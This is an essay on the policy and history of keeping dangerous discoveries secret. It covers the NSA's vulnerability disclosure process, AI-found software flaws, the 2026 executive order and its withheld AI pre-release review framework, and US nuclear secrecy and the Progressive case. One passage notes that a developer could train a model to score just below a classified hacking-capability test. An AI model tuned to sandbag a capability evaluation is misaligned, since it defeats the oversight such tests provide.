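Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Programmers introduced it in 2012, and outside researchers found it in 2014. Bloomberg News then reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years and used it to gather intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence's office denied this, saying that the agencies had learned of the flaw when the public did and would have disclosed anything so serious. To support the denial, the office revealed that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) existed and was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws.

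The denial may well be true, and no public evidence has contradicted it, but the appeal to the process was much weaker. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, later acknowledged that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, under its own internal procedure. The interagency board that should have checked the NSA barely functioned during most of the period in dispute.

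The NSA withheld the flaw behind EternalBlue, a tool for hacking Microsoft's Windows that the agency had used for more than five years, according to the Washington Post. After learning that someone had stolen the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel about 19,000 appointments. The NotPetya attack followed in June and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. Both attacks spread through a Windows flaw (Flashpoint, 2017).

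Secrecy was only one cause of this damage. The victims had not installed a patch that had been available for weeks, and NotPetya also spread by other means. Still, if Microsoft had learned of the flaw in 2012, most computers would have had the patch long before anyone stole the tool. Exploiting the flaw may have helped the NSA prevent attacks during those years, but the agency has published no account that would let outsiders compare the benefit with the harm.

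### How often others find the same flaw

Even if an agency guards its tools perfectly, someone else may discover the same flaw. The value of secrecy depends largely on how often this happens. Disclosing a flaw that nobody else would ever find would destroy a useful tool and protect no one. But if a foreign spy agency would find the flaw next month, keeping it secret would leave the public open to attack for the sake of a few weeks of use.

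Two studies from 2017 gave different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, obtained data on more than 200 zero-days from a private group that had collected them. About 5.7% became publicly known in a year through someone else's discovery, and the flaws remained undisclosed for almost seven years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. They counted how often different people had reported the same flaw, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have a second discoverer within a year.

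If the yearly rates stayed constant for five years, others would discover about 25 of an agency's 100 secret flaws at RAND's rate, and between 56 and 67 at the higher rates. Whether a policy of keeping flaws for years looks tolerable or reckless therefore depends on which estimate is used.

Neither study measures exactly what the board needs to know. The RAND researchers could see only discoveries that became public, so their estimate is probably too low. They missed any made by a rival agency that also kept quiet, and those are the most dangerous kind. Herr and his co-authors studied popular programs in which many people hunt for flaws, often for a reward, and some of those flaws are easy to find. Their estimate may therefore be too high for the obscure flaws that intelligence agencies prefer. The government could produce a better estimate from its own records by counting how often others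 also found a flaw it had kept, but it has not published such a count.

AI is likely to push the rate up, because many people can now run similar models over the same code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, has long given software makers 90 days before it publishes. It will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw soon anyway. *After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the government and argues that the coming flood of flaws requires changes to the VEP.

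### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. By withholding the model from others, Anthropic also decided who could find flaws with it first.

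Anthropic chose the participants itself. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations. It said it chose them because they build or maintain critical software. This is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, because a repair to Windows or Linux also reaches hospitals and small businesses outside the programme.

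All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Any reasonable list would have included most of them, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But Anthropic had a financial interest when it drew up the list, and nobody outside the company had to approve the choice. A rival bank, or a foreign government with its own software to protect, had no procedure for challenging its exclusion.

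*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that by Anthropic's count the programme found 6,202 apparent flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Reviewers had checked some of these flaws, and 90.6% of those checked were real. If the same share of the rest are real, the total is about 5,600. By comparison, the US government disclosed 39 flaws of all kinds in 2023. A board that circulates each flaw to ten departments could not handle thousands of them.

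The maintainers who must repair the flaws, often volunteers, are struggling too, and several told Anthropic that they had far too little capacity. A maintainer with 50 unrepaired flaws needs more time, but waiting is more dangerous when an attacker has a similar model and could find the same flaws. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, based on its work with the programming language PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, reports that under this plan the maintainers would decide who learns of a flaw first, since they know which users are most exposed.

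Anthropic soon lost sole control over access to its models. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that effectively took two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The same month, it gave itself a role in choosing who would get early access to such models.

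### GOLD EAGLE and the review framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft would have required companies to submit models for a 90-day review, and that Trump rejected it in May because he feared it would reduce America's advantage. The signed order is voluntary, and has two parts that affect who learns of a flaw first.

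One part created a clearinghouse, which the administration named GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the clearinghouse could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first.

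A central collection of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to an attacker, or to the NSA, which the Treasury had to consult when setting up the collection. The order does not bar agencies from using a flaw while the software's maker prepares a patch, and does not mention the VEP. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that the main legal protections for companies that share information would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them.

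The other part of the order concerns unreleased models. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered" using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public gets access after the partners do. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that isn't chosen cannot sue under the order.

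Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. While the government reviews a model, the company must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

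Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. As with the reported pause in cryptography research, a company may not feel free to refuse, especially after the export controls in June.

### The lawsuit and the 30 records

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government offices on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the organization's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight. The complaint calls this a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

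The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The most detailed account comes from a small news site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records with 60 pages in total and withheld every page:

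| Records | Pages | Main grounds for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

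Officials were already approving trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before they finished the text of the framework. They must have used some standard for those early approvals, but none of the listed records appears to contain one. The list also doesn't include any terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. The government cites the draft order for its legal authority, so the public cannot read the legal argument either.

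### Do the secret rules favour large firms?

More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest AI companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. This let them prepare for rules that smaller competitors had not seen, and perhaps shape them.

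Accounts differ on how many smaller firms the White House left out. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion. Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies attended, and a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to many more firms than the three leading ones. The White House could resolve the disagreement by publishing the attendee list.

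Nolan reports that some observers expect the exclusion of open models to help small developers catch up faster because they face fewer obligations, while others fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) adds that officials may include open models later. A small company planning a release next year therefore has to prepare without being able to read the rules or know whether they will apply to it.

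The choice of trusted partners may matter more than either of these. According to its letter, the government chose the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the White House cyber office. If most of the customers on those lists buy from the leading AI companies, a hospital or security firm that buys from a smaller developer has little chance of early access. Large AI companies can then offer their customers early access that competitors cannot match. This is an inference from one line of the letter, and nobody has yet identified a business that lost a sale for this reason. Large firms also face disadvantages that small ones avoid. Anthropic, for example, could not sell two of its models in June.

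The government has strong reasons to keep some of the withheld material secret. A developer who knew the details of the classified test could train a model to score just below the threshold. A list of organizations with early access would help a thief decide where to steal a model. Customer lists are ordinary business secrets, and officials must be able to discuss a draft order frankly with their lawyers.

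These reasons don't justify withholding the whole framework. It is hard to see the framework as an internal deliberation when officials call it complete and have already discussed its contents with competing companies. The government claims that it cannot separate out even one passage for release, yet the order it published in June already describes the 30-day period and the selection of partners. It could publish the criteria for trusted partners, how to apply and which office decides, without revealing the test or identifying any customer. Small developers could then prepare for a review, and companies left off the list could see which requirement they had missed.

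Protect Democracy knows that these records exist and can ask a court to order their release, unlike the maker of software with a secret flaw. A federal judge can inspect the 60 pages in private and decide whether each claim of secrecy is valid. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

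## Nuclear physics: from scientists' silence to secrecy by law, 1939–1979

In January 1939 physicists around the world learned that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy, a process called fission. The United States had almost no system for keeping scientific discoveries secret. Physicists who feared a bomb asked their colleagues not to publish, then set up a committee to review manuscripts. After the war, Congress made most new nuclear knowledge secret by law. The main history of these changes is Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021). In a scholarly discussion of the book, *Roundtable Review 15-11*, Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) describe a system that officials improvised and that people contested throughout.

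### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933, when he had the idea of a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off more. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which draws on private papers and interviews, describes how he suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money, because he had patented the idea.

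The discovery of fission made the danger much more plausible. In New York, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a chain reaction he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and preparing for it. Szilard was asking physicists to stop publishing, but not to stop their experiments as biologists would with recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

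On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, later Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. He warned that bombs might be possible and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which could keep a chain reaction going.

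Fermi and Szilard had made the same discovery at Columbia. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority of a small group of colleagues, and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold their papers. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the crucial number.

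On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a complete plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

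Joliot's group refused. According to Weart, they had several reasons:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power would come sooner.
- They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for that work.
- They did not expect every laboratory to keep to the agreement, and thought that copies sent around four countries would leak.
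- An American press release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already published their main result.

To the French, the proposal also seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. Szilard's plan lacked legitimacy in the sociological sense, because the people it would bind saw no reason to accept his right to propose it.

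Joliot cabled his final answer on about 6 April, and the Columbia physicists then released their own papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It prompted scientists in Germany to write to the education ministry and the war office about uranium, and George Thomson to warn the British government.

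Weart says that Szilard's effort failed disastrously. That fairly describes the effect in Germany, but Joliot's paper also started the British research that later encouraged the Americans. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, lists British reports among the reasons the United States expanded its project in 1941. If Joliot had not published, both Germany and the Allies might have started later.

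### The neptunium paper

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. *The Academy in World War II*, from the National Academies, counts almost a hundred articles on fission published worldwide by that autumn.

Szilard continued to hold back what he could. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how a reactor might work and asked the journal not to print it until he released it by telegram. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publishing, because they had not yet made their names. The government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves as they thought necessary.

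That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would show whether a reactor could use it. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, also asked him. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that predicted a new element, later named plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

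On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reporting their discovery of neptunium, an element heavier than uranium. Their result confirmed the first step in the process that Turner had described. Fission researchers as far away as Britain protested the publication.

McMillan and Abelson had not seen how their work bore on fission, so they were not defying anyone. They could not have learned of the connection from Turner's paper, which was secret. An author who knows only one result may be unable to judge how dangerous it is. This is a better argument for a central reviewer than distrust of authors, and it applies equally to a company whose AI has produced one piece of a hazardous answer while another company's AI has produced the rest. To judge such cases, however, the reviewer must know more secrets than anyone else.

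### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a way to organize the review. He had just joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, which is a private body that advises the government. He proposed a committee to control publication, and in 1940 began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. The council set up a general committee for all research of military interest under Luther Eisenhart, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. Smyth and Weart describe how it worked:

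1. An editor who was unsure whether a paper was safe to publish sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart.
2. Breit usually sent it to the rest of the subcommittee: Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, George Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner.
3. The members considered whether the journal should publish, and Breit told the editor the outcome.
4. If they decided against it, the journal kept the paper, and only a limited number of researchers could read it.

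Breit had no legal power over the journals, but they complied. By the summer of 1940 Germany was defeating France, and a request that had looked eccentric in 1939 now seemed reasonable. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The request also came from respected scientists through an established institution, rather than from a lone refugee. It was easy to carry out because one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly all important American physics papers. Within a year, 237 journals in many fields were cooperating with Eisenhart's committee.

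Authors who withheld a paper could keep their claim to the discovery. Breit told them he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The journal kept a record of when each paper arrived. In 1946 it printed the letter reporting evidence of plutonium, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), with a note that it had received the letter on 28 January 1941 and that the authors had voluntarily withheld it. Glenn Seaborg and McMillan still received credit after the five-year delay, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

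The committee was less satisfactory in other ways. All its members were scientists, and neither Smyth nor Weart mentions a written standard or a way for an author to appeal. The reviewers could also use the results they withheld in their own project. From June 1940, five of the six members of Breit's subcommittee sat on the government's uranium committee, and the sixth, Wigner, often advised it. This was sensible in wartime, and it may be why their judgements were good, but a company that reviewed its competitors' AI findings and could use them in the same way would have a large commercial advantage.

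The strongest safeguard was that authors could refuse to withhold their papers. The arrangement remained voluntary and nominally continued until at least June 1945, but by then the committee had few papers to review because most physicists had joined secret war work.

### What the silence achieved

The best evidence that secrecy helped is the carbon measurement that Fermi withheld. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and concluded that carbon would not work. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though Germany's project also lacked money and political support. The silence also misled scientists in other countries. Weart notes that British scientists, and at first Soviet ones, also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

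The lack of new fission papers was itself a clue to the American bomb project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had reported a discovery about fission in the *Physical Review* in 1940, with Konstantin Petrzhak, as Ptak recounts on a bookseller's history blog. In 1942 Flerov looked for responses in Western journals and found that papers on fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly building a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists drew the same conclusion from the *Physical Review* and pressed their government harder.

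Soviet spies supplied far more information than anyone could infer from a thinner journal, so the silence probably affected the timing of the Soviet project more than its outcome. TIME magazine even reported the silence during the war, writing that American scientific publications were under voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. A company that suddenly stopped publishing its AI's discoveries in a field would give its rivals a similar hint. It could avoid this by continuing to publish harmless results in that field, but only if it had enough of them.

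### Deciding what to release, 1945–1946

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department published Henry Smyth's history of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. It contained a great deal of science, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, warned readers in the foreword not to ask for more. Officials hoped that releasing some information would make it easier to protect the rest, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) quotes Wellerstein as saying that "disclosure could be a form of control as well."

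Scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the army to release reports on their work. In November 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman, his scientific adviser, to draft a policy. Tolman's committee had seven members, all scientists: Tolman, Robert Bacher, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer, Frank Spedding and Harold Urey. An army officer, John Ruhoff, served as secretary without a vote.

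The committee doubted that hiding scientific information could contribute to national security for long. It went through a list of the project's subjects and put each one into one of three categories:

- information that the government should release immediately;
- information whose release would serve the national welfare and long-term national security;
- information that the committee did not recommend releasing.

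For the middle category, the committee had to consider the benefits of publication as well as the danger. A reviewer who considers only the danger will withhold too much, since almost any discovery could help an enemy somehow.

Laboratory directors then chose documents to submit. A reviewer who knew the subject checked each one against the committee's guide and made a recommendation to the army's declassification office. President Truman approved the plan in March 1946, and the reviewers released about 500 documents by the end of the year. Many scientists outside the project thought this insignificant. The committee had been quick and fairly liberal, but all its members had worked on the bomb, and the general who appointed them could have ignored their advice.

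The papers that authors had withheld voluntarily were handled differently. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes what happened, based on letters found in the journal's archive. On 5 March 1946 Tate told Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, that he was about to publish 18 of them, and gave him the chance to object. Condon replied three weeks later that further delay would do "actual harm" by interfering with research. But he was worried about the "spy scare hysteria" and told Tate to consult Tolman.

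Tolman answered that a paper belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to ask anyone before publishing it. He still advised Tate to speak to Ruhoff, because publishing some details might breach the Espionage Act. No record shows whether Tate did. Many of the papers, including the ones on plutonium, appeared in the April issue. Breit's system had never set a date for releasing them, so the editor decided when to publish, with the authors' agreement.

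### Restricted Data

By the end of 1946 a new law had made Tolman's advice about legal duties out of date. Congress had been considering a bill to put atomic energy under civilian control, and in April a Senate committee added a secrecy provision that *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, calls draconian. Oppenheimer and others had favoured controlling nuclear materials instead of knowledge. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, suggests that the provision might never have existed if Groves, the official with the greatest interest in secrecy, had not helped to create alarm by leaking news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while the committee was at work.

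The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming national security. *About the blog*, a page on the blog Restricted Data, stresses that this meant "all data" on those subjects, not just data that the government had created or an official considered dangerous.

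Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it, which is why people call it "born secret". Other government information becomes secret only when an official decides that releasing it could harm national security, and the president's rules also require that it belong to the government or be under its control. The born-secret doctrine also covers more than a secrecy order, which the government imposes on a particular invention after someone applies for a patent.

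The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run nuclear reactors. They needed information to do this, so the government had to release more of it and give some companies access to the rest. Congress still kept Restricted Data as a category. The Act requires officials to keep reviewing what they can release, but sets no date on which a secret expires.

Without a set date for declassification, much depends on who is in charge. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary from 1993 to 1997, released a complete list of American nuclear tests, figures for stocks of bomb material and most of the secret research on one kind of fusion. Steven Aftergood, who wrote Secrecy News, concluded that choosing an open-minded official can matter more than rewriting the rules. But he agreed with Wellerstein that the lasting effect was limited, because O'Leary's successors behaved more like her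 predecessors.

Wellerstein thinks nuclear secrecy did little to stop other countries getting the bomb but greatly stifled debate about it, according to The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Secrecy helped the government silence critics. When the FBI and a congressional committee pursued members of a scientists' group that had campaigned for civilian control, officials often cited national security to withhold relevant information from the members' lawyers.

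This record is a stronger argument against the breadth of the law than against secrecy itself. A law that covers all data on a subject keeps the few dangerous details secret, but it also shields officials from embarrassment over accidents and waste. The record does not prove that the government should have released everything, since nobody can count the countries or terrorists that gave up for lack of a detail. Wellerstein himself accepts that many nuclear secrets should remain secret.

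### United States v. Progressive

The first serious test of the doctrine against the press came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, worked out the principle behind the hydrogen bomb from published material and interviews, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine. He and his editors wanted to show that the secrecy excluded citizens from the debate on nuclear weapons and did not prevent anyone from getting the bomb.

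Officials met the magazine's editors on 2 March and told them the article contained Restricted Data. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he could not believe a writer with so little training had so easily found perhaps the nation's most important secret. The government offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts, but the magazine refused.

The government then went to court. The federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March, after hearing both sides, according to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He made a last plea for the magazine to censor itself. When that failed, he granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which banned publication of the disputed parts until a full trial, and he issued his written findings two days later. The injunction was a prior restraint, the form of censorship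 that American courts are most reluctant to allow. Courts had briefly stopped newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a 1979 newspaper report, nevertheless called Warren's decision the first time that an American court had in effect censored the press.

The Atomic Energy Act allowed the government to seek an injunction against someone about to disclose Restricted Data, and Warren found that it had made its case under the Act. He also thought the ban was constitutional. The Supreme Court had said in 1931 that prior restraint might be acceptable in a few extreme cases, such as to stop the publication of troop movements in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case, two justices would have required the government to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren held that the article met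 that test too.

He weighed the two errors that any withholding body can make. Wrongly banning the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war, and press freedom would be of no use to the people killed. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner.

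The weakness of this argument is that it compares the size of the harms with little regard for their likelihood. If a judge did not have to estimate the chance of annihilation, even a tiny chance would justify banning almost anything. Warren also had to decide how much difference the article would make, given that Morland had found the idea without access to secrets. A hostile government with trained physicists could presumably have done the same.

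Much of the argument over that question took place in secret. The government classified some of the experts' sworn statements, so the public could not judge them. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he refused in a classified opinion. The defendants could not read it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, so they could not find out why they had lost.

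### How the case collapsed

The lawsuit failed to keep the idea secret. By suing, the government told every reader that Morland was broadly right, which created an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Other people then went looking for the idea themselves. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, although it cited material that anyone could read, and seven newspapers printed the letter. *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Parker, 2009) describes these events.

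Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, then set out his own account of the secret in a letter to another senator. On 16 September *The Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published the letter in full. Warren's order bound only the magazine and the people connected with it, so it could not stop another publication. The government dropped its case within days because the information was already public. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

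The ban had lasted six months. Knoll told The Harvard Crimson that the case had cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees by then, and called the financial effect catastrophic. A magazine can therefore suffer heavy losses even if it wins, and a poorer one might have accepted the government's rewrite. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, reports that the court record included more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had already revealed part of the supposed secret.

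Because the government withdrew, no higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional. No court settled whether Congress can make an idea secret when a private citizen works it out from public sources, either. Parker writes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent. A judge may well find it persuasive, but no court is bound to follow it. The government can still threaten to use the Act, and a publisher has to risk a long and expensive case to find out whether the threat is lawful.

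### Private data and private AI

The government has rarely used its power over private discoveries since then. In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced that it had classified information about SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains that Australian scientists had developed the process privately in 1992, and that the government could not have classified it under its ordinary rules.

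Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that the SILEX decision was the first use of the power in over twenty years and that critics had called such use unconstitutional. Secrecy News later described SILEX as the only case, then corrected itself after the department's head of classification recalled at least one more, also involving lasers. Even specialists were unsure how many cases there had been, which is a reason to want a public register. The department at least announced the decision, so people could object to it without knowing how SILEX worked.

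The Act's definition covers data no matter who or what produces it. If a student asked a company's AI about nuclear weapons and it worked out something new, the answer would apparently be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen. The student would probably not know this. The main criminal penalties for disclosure apply to people who intend it to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or who have reason to believe it will, so an innocent user has little to fear. The company is in a harder position because it might store the answer and show it to safety engineers who lack security clearances.

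The company also could not easily find out whether the answer was secret. AI models make mistakes, and a wrong answer about a weapon might be worthless. To check, the company would have to ask the Department of Energy, and a confirmation that the answer was correct would itself be sensitive. Outside reviewers who might challenge the department's view could not see the answer without the department's permission. Thousands of an AI company's conversations could raise the problem that Morland's editors faced with one article.

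SILEX is therefore a poor guide to how the doctrine would work for AI. It was a single identifiable technology, and the owner of an enrichment process has good reason to cooperate with the government because it needs permission to build a plant. An AI's answer may have no owner who wants to protect it, and another company's model may give the same answer to someone else the next day. *The Progressive* is the closer comparison because the government could silence the people it had found but not others who could work out the same thing.

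Most subjects have no such law. A finding about a disease or a weakness in encryption is not automatically secret, which is partly why American officials had to ask AI companies to stop their work on cryptography in 2026. Congress could create a similar category for hazardous AI findings. This would settle who has the power to decide and would bind a laboratory that, like Joliot's, preferred to publish. But if the category covered all data on a subject, it would make harmless and useful answers secret along with dangerous ones, and people would have to persuade an official to declassify the harmless answers they had received.

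## Recombinant DNA: scientists, officials and citizens as judges, 1973–1978

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Drug companies now use the technique to make insulin, but at first nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying foreign genes might spread disease. The biologists stopped some of their experiments until they could agree on how to do them safely, but unlike the physicists who kept quiet about fission, they did not try to hide their results. Over the next few years scientists, federal officials and the residents of one American city each decided whether the work should go ahead.

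### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during much of the dispute.

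Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, wanted to share his hybrid viruses only with laboratories that acknowledged the hazards and agreed to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. NIH eventually adopted Lewis's condition, but some researchers broke the agreement. A company that shares a hazardous AI finding with selected outsiders would have the same difficulty, because it cannot easily supervise what they do with it.

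In June 1973 biologists at a conference learned how easily a new enzyme let them splice DNA. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy chose Berg to lead a committee. The need soon became more urgent because, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some scientists requesting the necessary materials were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

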